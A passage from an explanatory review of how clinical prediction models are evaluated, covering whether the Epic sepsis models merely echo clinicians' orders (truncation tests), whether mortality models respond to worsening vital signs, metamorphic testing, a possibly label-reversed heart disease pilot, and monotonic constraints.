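Take again the woman of 38 who is recovering from a bowel operation. A nurse notices her rapid breathing at 02:00, and a doctor orders blood cultures and a lactate test at 02:20. The model's next score, at 02:30, includes the two orders and triggers an alert. At 05:00 she meets the formal criteria for sepsis. The hospital could report that the model gave two and a half hours' warning. Yang and colleagues split this figure into two parts:

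time from alert to sepsis = (time from alert to recognition) + (time from recognition to sepsis).

Here that is 150 minutes = −10 minutes + 160 minutes. The alert came ten minutes after the doctor had acted, so all of the apparent warning time falls between the doctor's recognition of the condition and the point when the patient met the formal criteria.

This differs from data leakage in the usual sense, which means using information that did not yet exist or was not yet visible at the time of the prediction. It would be leakage if the 02:30 score had used her discharge diagnosis, a note from the next morning or a lactate result that the laboratory had not yet reported. Developers can prevent this by reconstructing the record exactly as it stood at 02:30, but doing so would not remove the culture order, which was in the record by 02:20. Terminology varies. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024)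 use "label leakage" for predictions that come after treatment has begun, even when every input was available on time (*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*).

Whether a model should use a culture order as an input depends on what the model is for. If a hospital wants to rank patients already under investigation for sepsis, so that the sickest get an intensive care bed first, the order is available and useful. It can't help a model warn of sepsis before anyone suspects it, because no one has placed the order yet.

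Deleting orders from the inputs solves only part of the problem. A worried nurse takes the pulse more often, so the number of vital signs recorded can also reflect clinicians' suspicion. Their judgement can also affect how the outcome is defined. If developers date the start of sepsis by the first antibiotic, they train the model to predict when doctors will start treatment.

### How the truncation test works

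Kamran and colleagues devised a direct test of whether a model works before clinicians respond. It needs only the model's stored scores and the times of orders, so a hospital can apply it to a proprietary model whose formula it doesn't have. In general form, the procedure is:

1. Choose a recognition proxy, for example the first blood culture order, before looking at the results. Decide in advance how to treat patients without such an order and orders that staff place routinely.
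2. Discard every score that comes after the proxy or after the patient meets the criteria for the outcome, whichever is earlier.
3. Calculate the AUROC and calibration from the remaining scores. Compare them with the figures for all scores before the outcome, using the same patients and time horizon where possible.
4. Repeat the analysis with other plausible proxies.

No proxy records the moment at which a clinician first became concerned. Yang and colleagues compare four kinds:

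| Recognition proxy | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A note that mentions suspicion | Closest to the moment of recognition | Staff may write it late or not at all |
| An order for a culture, lactate test or scan | Has a clear time stamp | May be routine screening |
| Antibiotics, fluids or transfer to intensive care | Easy to define | Usually later, since it follows a decision |
| A diagnosis code or registry entry | Easy to extract | May be days late |

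### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic record software, developed its first sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters. The model is a penalized logistic regression that produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Its predictors include antibiotics. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUROC of 0.63, lower than Epic had claimed. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap mainly to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model had therefore learned to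 predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. The researchers instead used criteria closer to those of the American public health authorities.

The university also says the team removed scores from after clinicians had intervened. But Kamran and colleagues, who worked at the same hospital, describe the earlier analysis as using scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria, which usually happens after clinicians intervene. The 0.63 therefore does not measure how well the model performed before clinicians recognized sepsis.

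Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. The company said the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suitable for a rapid response team but not for ward doctors, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before they use the model. A different threshold would change the number of false alarms but not the AUROC, which covers all thresholds.

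Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might have missed, which is a benefit if staff act on the alerts. However, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients for each of the 183.

Kamran and colleagues then applied the truncation test to 77,582 hospitalisations at the same medical centre, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score before the cut-off, since that score determines whether an alert would have fired. They used orders for blood cultures, lactate tests, antibiotics and intravenous fluids as proxies for clinicians' recognition of sepsis. The table gives the AUROC for each cut-off. The second and later rows also exclude scores that came after the patient met the sepsis criteria.

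| Scores included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 |
| Before the first order for fluids | 0.61 |
| Before the first order for antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 |
| Before the first blood culture order | 0.53 |
| Before the first order for a lactate test or blood culture | 0.49 |
| Before the first of all four kinds of order | 0.47 |

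The 0.87 is of little clinical interest because it includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis. The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 matters more. At Michigan's alert threshold, the share of septic patients whom the model flagged fell from 38% to 20%, and only 5% of the patients it flagged went on to develop sepsis. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, clinicians placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the formal criteria. The median culture order came 46 minutes before the criteria were met, and the median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before.

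The fall may not come entirely from the model's reliance on orders, because an earlier cut-off also leaves less information about the patient. The median number of laboratory and medication orders in the record was 22 at the first proxy, compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the same two cut-offs.

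The comparison model lost 0.09 and the Epic model 0.15, so more than half of Epic's loss could have occurred without any reliance on orders. This division is rough, because having less data may not affect the two models equally, and nursing scores can also reflect staff concern. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, says only that the team suspects some of the model's data encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. The evidence more strongly supports the practical conclusion that, at this hospital, the model could not identify patients with sepsis before staff responded to them.

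Using each patient's highest score may have lowered the AUROC further. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours, while the other patients stayed for a median of 86 hours. If the analysis included scores from the other patients' whole stays, those patients had many more chances to reach a high score. This could explain why the AUROC fell slightly below 0.5, which is otherwise odd for a model with any valid inputs.

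Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that these studies found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and that patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Both results can be true even if the model only flags patients whom clinicians already suspect of having sepsis, since an alert might speed up a treatment that a busy team has already considered.

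The evidence on deaths is weak, however. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 44% comes from a before-and-after comparison that identified sepsis by billing codes. Greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if treatment did not improve. Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in the timing of antibiotics.

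### The updated model passes a similar test

In 2022, Epic released a second version, an ensemble of gradient-boosted trees that hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems, each of which had first tuned the model to its own patients. The researchers defined sepsis by Sepsis-3, a widely used research definition that requires signs of organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. They counted an infection as suspected if the patient had both a body fluid culture and antibiotics.

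They then moved the cut-off from the time of sepsis to the earliest order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. If a patient had no such order before meeting the criteria, the original cut-off stayed in place.

| Health system | AUROC before sepsis | AUROC before the earliest order | Median warning before sepsis | Median warning before the earliest order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.3 hours | 7.1 hours |
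| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 10.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.9 hours | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 4.2 hours | 3.2 hours |

The range fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Wong and colleagues also ran the old model silently on the same patients. It scored 0.65 to 0.84 before sepsis and did not maintain even moderate performance before the earliest order. The new model beat it at every site, so easier patients or a different definition of sepsis do not fully explain the improvement.

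But the small fall doesn't rule out that the new model relies on what clinicians do. According to Dutta and colleagues, its inputs include drugs given, procedures and nursing assessments. At three of the four sites, the median warning time shrank by an hour or less, so the new cut-off may have removed few scores, which would not be surprising because cultures and antibiotics are part of this study's definition of sepsis. Patients whose sepsis no one treated don't count as cases, although an early warning would help them most.

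The alerts could also have raised the measured accuracy. Staff at all four sites received them, and an alert that prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics helps create the label the researchers use to score the model. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but note that sepsis rates did not change after the switch. Dutta and colleagues avoided it by running the new model silently in nine hospitals around Boston, where it had an AUROC of 0.89 over 198,494 encounters. Visible alerts are therefore unlikely to explain most of the new model's accuracy.

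The mix of patients matters more. In the Boston study, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Few of these patients had sepsis, and they are easy to rank below those who did. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75. Wong and colleagues likewise included everyone who came to the emergency department, whereas Kamran and colleagues studied inpatients. The difference between 0.47 and 0.80–0.90 therefore overstates how much Epic improved the model.

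Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's test. For Sepsis-3, cutting off the scores at the first culture or antibiotic order did not lower the AUROC, which appears to contradict Kamran's result. But their time of sepsis was itself the first qualifying culture or antibiotic, so this cut-off could hardly remove anything. When they cut off the scores at the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. In their discussion, they nevertheless conclude that performance before recognition did not degrade significantly under any definition, which is hard to reconcile with this drop.

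The fall to 0.75 doesn't show reliance on lactate orders either. It most likely happened because the lactate analysis covered a sicker group, in which more patients had sepsis and the rest were harder to tell apart from them. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same time, and this measure tends to rise when the outcome is more common among the patients tested.

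### False alarms and missing scores

Even if the new model often gives a warning before staff act, its warnings must be accurate enough to act on. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model flagged 60% of the patients with sepsis. At these thresholds, 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. Staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis within the next 12 hours. The thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 points across sites, so one hospital cannot simply copy another's setting.

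Epic advises against using the model's scores in the first hour of a hospital visit if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. They made up 10% to 30% of the septic patients, depending on the site. For these patients, the warning depends on whether someone has already ordered and processed a blood test.

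Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, question the usual practice of judging the model by each patient's highest score. They studied 31,951 hospitalisations in three Massachusetts hospitals that used the new model without local tuning. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score. When they tested hour by hour whether the scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

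Silencing further alerts for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do, lowered the AUROC to 0.53. An early false alarm can block a useful later alert.

One reason for the gap is that patients without sepsis stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, which gave them few chances to reach a high score. The reverse was true in Kamran's study, so the same scoring method can make a model look better in one hospital population and worse in another. But 0.62 is probably too pessimistic for a tuned model. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions over 12 hours. An hour-by-hour average also gives the model no credit for reflecting that sepsis is most common soon after arrival.

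TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports on a meta-analysis that found an average AUROC of 0.65 for Epic's sepsis model. Epic replied that most of the underlying studies had tested its first-generation models, and it cited the four-system validation as later, independent evidence for the current one. Epic's reply is reasonable on AUROC, but the same validation also found a heavy alert burden and large differences between hospitals.

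### Why a fall after truncation is hard to interpret

Yang and colleagues warn that truncation changes which patients and predictions remain, and how common the outcome is among them. The fall in AUROC therefore does not measure how much clinicians' judgement contributed.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A model uses only temperature and blood pressure, measured on a fixed schedule, so it cannot draw on anyone's suspicion. Of 100 patients with sepsis, 60 are obviously ill and 40 have subtle signs. The model ranks an obvious case above 95% of the patients without sepsis and a subtle case above 60% of them:

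AUROC = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.81.

Doctors order cultures for the 60 obvious cases before the model produces its first score. Truncation therefore removes all of these patients' scores, and the AUROC for the remaining 40 is 0.60. The fall from 0.81 to 0.60 does not measure the model's reliance on orders, because orders are not among its inputs. The lower figure is still the relevant one for a hospital that wants help with the patients its doctors have not yet recognised.

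The truncation test can also miss a model's reliance on what clinicians have already done. A nurse may become uneasy an hour before the first order and start checking the patient's pulse every ten minutes. A model that uses the number of pulse readings would then appear to give an hour's warning. Truncating the data at an earlier proxy for concern, such as a change in monitoring frequency, may help if the hospital records it. The test also does not show whether a score would rise if the patient's blood pressure fell. Checking that requires changing the input and recalculating the score.

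If the truncated AUROC remains high, the developer can say that the model predicts future sepsis before the chosen proxy. Yang and colleagues require an independent judgement of when an existing deterioration first became recognisable before the developer can claim that the model detected it earlier than the staff did. They suggest that expert reviewers read each record in stages, seeing only what was available at each time. For a patient three days after pancreatic surgery, the reviewers might see the drain fluid, vital signs and laboratory results available by 06:00, but not whether the patient later developed a leak.

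Suppose the reviewers see no departure from normal recovery at 06:00 but agree on one at 10:00, and the surgeon orders a scan at 14:00. An alert at 12:00 would support the claim that the model detected the problem before the surgeon's order. An alert at 05:00 would count as a prediction of a later change, and one at 08:00 would be ambiguous because the change became recognisable sometime between the two reviews. Yang and colleagues have not yet applied this procedure to patient data, so it is unclear how often reviewers would agree or how long the reviews would take.

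## Does the predicted risk rise when the patient gets worse?

The most direct test of a model's responsiveness is to change the readings in a patient's record and recalculate the risk. For the 38-year-old woman recovering from a bowel operation, a developer would raise her lactate from 1.1 to 4.8 mmol/L, leave the rest of the record unchanged, and check whether her predicted risk moves from 1%. The test needs no outcome data and works on any model that accepts new inputs. But someone has to decide how much the risk should rise, and the published tests are weakest on this point.

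### Changing the vital signs of healthy patients

Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, tested models that predict death in hospital and five-year survival with cancer. For the hospital models, they used 48 hours of readings from intensive care patients, with 21,139 records from the MIMIC-III dataset (13.2% deaths) and 30,681 from eICU (11.5% deaths). For the cancer models, they used American SEER registry data on 248,751 breast cancer cases (12.7% deaths) and 205,555 lung cancer cases (84% deaths).

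Most of the mortality results concern three models: an LSTM, a channel-wise LSTM and a logistic regression. An LSTM is a neural network that processes the record hour by hour, updating a summary of what came before. The channel-wise version first processes each vital sign in its own small network and then combines the results. Logistic regression cannot process a sequence, so its inputs were six statistics (such as the mean and the maximum) for each of 17 measurements over seven stretches of the 48 hours, or 714 features in all.

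Pias and colleagues built the test cases from five real MIMIC-III patients who survived and whose average readings were all in the healthy range. To change one vital sign, they replaced the patient's readings with 48 hourly readings scattered around a chosen value. They repeated this for each value between the lowest and highest in the data, in steps of one. They also changed vital signs in pairs, such as systolic and diastolic blood pressure, and moved six into dangerous ranges at once: both blood pressures, blood sugar, breathing rate, heart rate and temperature. This gave 7,075 single-change cases, 42,500 pairs and 126,950 six-change cases. Another 970 cases varied the Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores eye, speech and movement responses.

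In the last 12 cases, the patient deteriorates over time. The researchers used the LSTM itself to choose the changes, through a method called gradient ascent. For every reading in a healthy patient's record, they calculated how much the LSTM's error would grow if the reading changed slightly. The patient had survived, so the error grows when the predicted risk of death rises. They then moved the readings a small step in the direction that increased the error most, and repeated the process. In nine cases a single vital sign worsened, and in the other three, oxygen saturation, temperature and diastolic blood pressure worsened together.

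Two doctors reviewed all 12 of these cases and six of the others, and gave each a risk between 0 and 1. Pias and colleagues used published healthy ranges to label the remaining 177,489 cases. If a vital sign stayed in a dangerous range, they counted the case as a death. A model passed such a case only if its predicted risk exceeded its alert threshold, about 0.22.

| Change to the record | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
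|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign in a dangerous range | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Six vital signs in dangerous ranges | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| One vital sign deteriorating | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Three vital signs deteriorating | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The channel-wise LSTM did worst on single changes and best on six at once. Most single changes raised its predicted risk only slightly or not at all. Very rapid breathing, for example, raised the average predicted risk only to 0.05. Several abnormal signs together often pushed the risk over the threshold.

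The logistic regression did far worse with six changes than with one. When all six vital signs were dangerously high, its predicted risk was lower than for the healthy patient in every case. A logistic regression adds a fixed amount to its score for each unit of a feature, so its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as that feature increases. Low temperature and low blood pressure kill more intensive care patients than high values do, which gives these features negative coefficients. The model therefore predicts a lower risk for a patient with a fever or very high blood pressure. Of the 17 measurements, 13 had negative coefficients, so the reductions in risk added up when several measurements were high together.

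Of the three models, only the LSTM predicted a higher risk at both ends of the systolic blood pressure range, and none did so for any other vital sign. The LSTM's predicted risk hardly changed with blood sugar. The average activation of its units usually changed by only 0.01 to 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the normal and dangerous blood sugar ranges, compared with about 0.15 for low temperature or rapid breathing.

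On the Glasgow Coma Scale, the logistic regression did best, predicting a risk of at least 0.3 for every severe injury. The channel-wise LSTM predicted a risk of 0.01 for a patient with full eye and speech scores but no movement, and 0.58 for one with the same eye and speech scores and a better movement score. The patient who cannot move should have the higher risk, although patients who speak coherently and cannot move at all must be very rare.

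The deterioration results favour the LSTM because its own gradients were used to generate the test cases, which is unrelated to the model's quality. Gradient ascent changes a record until the LSTM's predicted risk approaches the alert threshold, and the LSTM's average predicted risk on the cases it caught was 0.22 or 0.23. Another model's gradients would have produced different cases.

### Boosted trees barely reacted, but random forests did

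Pias and colleagues also ran the single-change tests on tree ensembles. XGBoost and AdaBoost, an older boosting method, hardly responded to any vital sign, although both did well on ordinary test patients. The random forest responded to most vital signs in both intensive care datasets, but not to dangerously rapid breathing. On the cancer data, none of the three responded to worsening disease, except that AdaBoost responded to the number of cancerous lymph nodes in lung cancer patients.

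A tree's prediction stays constant beyond its last cut-off. If the highest cut-off for breathing rate is 30 a minute, the model predicts the same risk at 31 as at 60, other things being equal. Extreme values are rare, so splitting on them does little to reduce the training error, and the trees may have no cut-off where the danger begins. Pias and colleagues do not explain why the random forest did better on vital signs, but a plausible reason is that its random feature subsets spread the splits across more vital signs. They attribute the cancer models' problems to the encoding of the data, which turned 56 features into more than 1,400 mostly empty columns.

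The tests of the trees and the logistic regression may also have changed more than the vital sign's values. One of the six summary statistics was the number of measurements, and the artificial series contained a reading for every hour. If the original patient had fewer readings, the altered record would make the patient appear more closely monitored, which models can treat as a sign of danger.

A transformer, a newer type of network, responded more than the LSTM did. Its predicted risk rose for both very low and very high systolic blood pressure, though only weakly for low pressure. It did not respond to very slow breathing or high fever.

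### Rebalancing the data and ranking the features

Pias and colleagues retrained the LSTM in three ways to compensate for the small number of deaths in the training data, which could explain these results, but none gave a general improvement. SMOTE and AdaSyn add artificial deaths by interpolating between real ones, and reweighting makes each real death count for more in training. With SMOTE, the LSTM still predicted a low risk for patients with very rapid breathing, high fever or very high blood pressure. AdaSyn improved the response to high systolic pressure but made other responses worse. Reweighting improved the response to low systolic pressure on eICU but worsened it on MIMIC-III.

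Interpolation cannot produce readings more extreme than those already in the data. Most readings in these datasets cluster in the middle of the range, and individual vital signs look much the same in patients who died and those who survived. Reweighting therefore gives more weight to deaths that mostly happened at ordinary readings. Fixing this would require adding either medical knowledge about extreme readings or data from patients who had them.

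Importance rankings did not reliably identify the weak responses either. Oxygen saturation ranked only fifteenth among the LSTM's features, and its predicted risk did not rise when oxygen was low. But blood sugar and temperature ranked high, and the response to them was still inadequate. A ranking averages over ordinary patients, so small differences within the normal range can give a feature a high rank even if the predicted risk stays flat at dangerous values.

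In the gradient-generated cases where several vital signs could change, gradient ascent mainly lowered oxygen saturation and temperature. Pias and colleagues infer that these are the LSTM's top features, which contradicts oxygen's place in the ranking. The conflict may arise because gradients describe small changes near a healthy record. The researchers also chose a different step size for each vital sign, which itself affects how much each one changes.

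### How realistic were the test patients?

The first problem is that the tests label every patient in a dangerous range as a death, so an accurate model can fail them. The breast cancer tests show this most clearly. Pias and colleagues set the tumour grade of 21,723 surviving patients to 4, the most aggressive. The model raised an alert for only 6.7% of them, which the paper counted as a failure. But 79% of the patients with grade 4 tumours in the study's data (2,362 of 3,002) survived five years, and the model raises an alert when predicted survival is below 71%. A perfectly calibrated model that used only the grade would therefore predict 79% survival for every altered patient and raise no alerts.

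The same objection may apply to some of the vital signs, since high blood pressure alone doesn't give a patient a 22% chance of dying in hospital. The abstract's figure of 66% of injuries missed by the mortality models therefore shouldn't be read as an error rate. A fairer test is whether the predicted risk rose at all compared with the healthy patient's. When all six vital signs were dangerously high, it rose in more than 90% of cases for the channel-wise LSTM, two thirds for the LSTM and none for the logistic regression. The channel-wise LSTM looks much better on this test, but the objection hardly explains the logistic regression's result.

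The test patients were also far from the MIMIC-III training data. Pias and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount the values in one dataset must shift to match the distribution in another. The distance was 12.4 for ordinary test patients and 33.4 for the six-change cases. Predictions are often erratic this far from a model's training data. A patient with one extreme reading and 48 hours of otherwise perfect health may not exist, and a model might reasonably treat the reading as a sensor error.

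Pias and colleagues accept that poor performance is expected at this distance. They also suggest that the breast cancer model caught at least 90% of cases with three severe features at once partly because those cases were closer, at a distance of 9.8. But ordinary test patients in the breast cancer data were only 2.1 away, so the severe cases were almost five times as far away as ordinary ones, compared with less than three times for the six vital signs. The distance also depends on the units of the features, so distances in the two datasets are not comparable.

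Another objection is that real patients with such readings receive treatment. Nurses do not leave a blood sugar of 30 mg/dL untreated for two days, so the records contain almost no one like the test patients. Patients who briefly had such a reading often survived because they were treated. Low predicted risks may be correct for treated patients, as with asthma in the pneumonia models, but an alarm has to identify patients before they are treated.

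Finally, almost all of the 177,507 test cases derive from the same five people, so that number is not a sample size in the usual sense. The tests show how the models behave across a wide range of readings for a few otherwise healthy patients. No experiment in the study measures how often a model would miss a real deteriorating patient.

Pias and colleagues suggest that hospitals apply simple rules first, so that an obviously dangerous reading triggers an alert without any model. This would cover the extreme cases in their tests. It would help less with the woman in the example, because her blood pressure of 92 is not alarming on its own. Pias and colleagues also note that writing rules for readings that change over time takes a lot of work.

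### Metamorphic relations

Software engineers have long faced a similar problem with programs whose correct output nobody knows. Metamorphic testing checks instead whether two related inputs give outputs that stand in the right relation. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, propose it for clinical models. If x is a patient's record, x′ the same record after a harmful change, and f the predicted risk, then the rule is

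f(x′) ≥ f(x) − ε,

where ε is a small tolerance, here 0.01. A model violates the rule if its predicted risk falls by more than one percentage point after the change. For a beneficial change, the direction is reversed. For a change that should make no difference, the two predictions have to lie within 0.05 of each other.

Wu and colleagues list 12 rules for how an intensive care model's predictions should respond to changes in a patient's data. The predicted risk of death should not fall when age rises by ten years or when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L. The predicted risk of sepsis should not fall when temperature goes above 38.3 °C or below 36 °C. Swapping the recorded type of intensive care unit should not change the predicted risk of death. They took most of the rules from clinical guidelines. They plan to have doctors review each rule and to check its direction in real patient data, but have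 done neither so far.

As written, the rules detect a response in the wrong direction but not a missing one. The model that leaves the woman's risk at 1% when her lactate reaches 4.8 passes, since 1% is not lower than 1%. To test responsiveness, the rule would have to demand a minimum rise:

f(x′) ≥ f(x) + δ.

Clinicians would then need to agree on δ for each kind of patient, which is much harder than agreeing on the direction of change. Pias and colleagues in effect required the risk to rise above an alert threshold, which is why their labels are open to dispute.

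### A pilot that may have used reversed labels

Wu and colleagues tried five rules on a small public dataset of 303 patients examined for heart disease at the Cleveland Clinic. They trained three models on 80% of the patients and applied the rules to the remaining 61. The table shows how many of the 61 predictions violated each rule. ST depression is a change in the electrocardiogram during exercise that suggests the heart muscle is short of oxygen.

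| Change to the record | Logistic regression (AUROC 0.871) | Random forest (0.900) | Neural network (0.849) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age + 5 years | 0.0% | 32.8% | 39.3% |
| Resting blood pressure + 15 mmHg | 67.2% | 31.1% | 49.2% |
| Cholesterol + 30 mg/dL | 80.3% | 45.9% | 29.5% |
| ST depression + 1 | 86.9% | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Sex swapped (no change expected) | 86.9% | 63.9% | 27.9% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models with a competitive AUROC can contradict medical knowledge for a large share of patients. Most strikingly, all three models predicted a lower risk for most patients when their ST depression got worse, even though doctors use this sign to diagnose heart disease.

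A simpler explanation is that the labels were reversed. Wu and colleagues write that 54.5% of the 303 patients had heart disease. But the original documentation, *Heart Disease Databases* (Aha, 1988), lists 164 patients without disease and 139 with it, so the correct figure is 45.9%, and 54.1% had no disease. *Typical Angina, Reversed* (Pattabhi, 2026) found that two widely used copies of the dataset on the data-sharing site Kaggle reverse the outcome, and one of them has 303 rows. A 303-row version in circulation marks 165 patients with a 1, which gives the same 54.5% that Wu and colleagues report.

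If the pilot used such a copy, its models predicted the probability of having no heart disease. A worse electrocardiogram should lower that probability, so the negative coefficient that the logistic regression learned for ST depression would be correct. The use of such a copy is still an inference. Wu and colleagues cite the original repository, and Pattabhi does not discuss their pilot. The 54.5% could be an error in the text. The logistic regression's positive coefficient for age also fits reversed labels less well, though age may add little once a model has the other 12 features. Applying the five rules to the original file would settle whether the pilot used a reversed copy.

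If the labels were reversed, most of the table would change. In a logistic regression, a feature moves every patient's risk in the same direction, so that model's violations for blood pressure, cholesterol and ST depression would all disappear, and new ones would appear for age. In the other two models, at most 23% of patients could still violate the ST depression rule. The figures for sex would stay the same, because that rule only limits the size of the change. Those figures are weak evidence of a fault anyway, because sex does predict heart disease in these patients.

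The AUROC could not have shown that the labels were reversed, because a model trained and tested on reversed labels ranks patients just as well. Checking whether predicted risk rises as patients get worse can show it. If the labels were reversed, then the test worked and the researchers misread the result. They attributed the violations to what the models had learned and did not mention the labels as a possible cause.

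Pattabhi describes the same kind of misreading for another error in these data. The documentation lists the four types of chest pain in reverse order, so the code for "asymptomatic" marks patients with typical angina, the pain most characteristic of heart disease. Correcting the names changed the AUROC of random forests and boosted trees by at most 0.002. But of 32 papers that stated how a named type of chest pain affects risk, 25 gave a direction inconsistent with the corrected names, and nine offered a medical explanation for the error. Pattabhi advises researchers to check the data before explaining a finding that contradicts settled knowledge.

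Wu and colleagues also planted an error by reversing the sign of every blood pressure, so that 130 became −130, and then retrained the models. The AUROC changed by at most 0.007. The apparent shift of 31 to 67 percentage points in the violation rate only reflects missing tests. Adding 15 to −130 gives −115, which is outside the permitted range of 80 to 220, so a plausibility filter excluded all 61 patients. A check for impossible values would have found the error without any metamorphic relation.

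The planted error was also nearly harmless, because a model retrained on the negative values can learn the opposite coefficient. Reversing the sign after training, as a faulty data feed might, would be a more informative test.

### Why equally accurate models can respond differently

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, found predictions that moved in the wrong direction in a much larger dataset. They studied 85,432 men who had surgery or radiotherapy for prostate cancer, 74.9% of whom were alive ten years later, and trained XGBoost to predict ten-year survival from 23 features. Five clinicians answered a survey about how each feature should affect survival, other things being equal. After further discussion, the team settled on nine features for which higher values should only lower the predicted chance of survival,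 including age, other illnesses, tumour stage, PSA (a protein in the blood that prostate tumours release) and the Gleason patterns, which grade how abnormal the cancer cells look.

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. Making one involves setting the feature to the same value for every test patient, averaging the predictions, and repeating this for each value. The XGBoost model was trained on 68,345 patients and had an AUROC of 0.77, but its plots for tumour stage, PSA and the secondary Gleason pattern showed predicted survival both rising and falling as the disease got worse. The increases occurred at common values as well as rare ones, so a shortage of patients with those values cannot explain all of them.

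Vallon and colleagues attribute such behaviour partly to underspecification, meaning the same data and training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out patients. If two models differ only in how they treat a few intermediate stages, a developer comparing their AUROCs has no reason to prefer the sensible one.

Developers can use a monotonic constraint to stop a model from predicting better survival as tumour stage rises. XGBoost then rejects any split on stage that would give the higher stages better predicted survival. If it accepts a split that predicts 80% survival for the lower stages and 70% for the higher ones, it uses the midpoint, 75%, as a limit. Later splits can't take any patient in the lower-stage group below 75% or any patient in the higher-stage group above it. Raising the stage therefore can't improve any patient's predicted survival, whereas a partial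 dependence plot shows only the average across patients.

With constraints on all nine features, the AUROC was again 0.77. Vallon and colleagues compared constrained and unconstrained models at training sizes from 100 to 8,000 patients, with 300 random samples at each size. With 100 or 200 patients, the constrained models were more accurate, because the clinicians' knowledge made up for the lack of data. With 300 or more patients, the two were equally accurate.

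The average difference between the two models' predicted survival shrank as the training data grew, then levelled off above zero. So more data removed some of the cases where predicted risk moved in the wrong direction by chance, but it did not make the unconstrained model behave like the constrained one.

Vallon and colleagues also forced all nine features in the opposite direction, so that older men with more advanced cancer had to have better predicted survival. Accuracy fell markedly at every training size, which shows that the AUROC is sensitive enough to register a constraint. The original constraints did not reduce accuracy, because the clinicians were right about the overall direction in these data. If treatment has masked a danger, a medically correct constraint would contradict the records and could lower the AUROC. The study covers only one disease, and Vallon and colleagues have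 not checked whether the constraints reduce accuracy in particular groups of patients.

Clinicians could not easily distinguish the two models by their explanations. Six of them compared both models' SHAP charts for 216 patients and chose the better prediction. They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. They chose it somewhat more often when the two charts differed more, which Vallon and colleagues take as a sign that clinicians' feedback could one day help train such models. For now, changing the inputs is a more reliable way to find predicted risks that move in the wrong direction than showing clinicians the charts.

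A model can satisfy a monotonic constraint without responding to the constrained feature. A model that ignores lactate satisfies the constraint that predicted risk must not fall as lactate rises. The constraint also does not suit blood sugar, temperature or blood pressure, because both high and low values are dangerous. A developer could replace each of these with two features, the distance below the normal range and the distance above it, and require that the risk never fall as either one grows. Whether the risk then rises enough would still depend on how many patients in the training data have readings outside the normal range.

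## Do the same features dominate for every demographic group?

A model's most important features can differ between men and women, or between younger and older patients, even when the model applies one formula to everyone. Developers usually find such differences by calculating SHAP values for all patients and averaging their absolute values within each group. If a feature's average differs between two groups, the model may be using the feature differently in each, or the feature's values may vary more in one group than in the other.

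### One formula, different importances

Take an invented linear model that adds 0.1 points to a risk score for every year of age, in a population with an average age of 60. In a linear model, a feature's interventional SHAP value is its coefficient times the patient's distance from the average, so an 80-year-old gets 0.1 × (80 − 60) = 2 points for age. A hospital applies the model to three groups:

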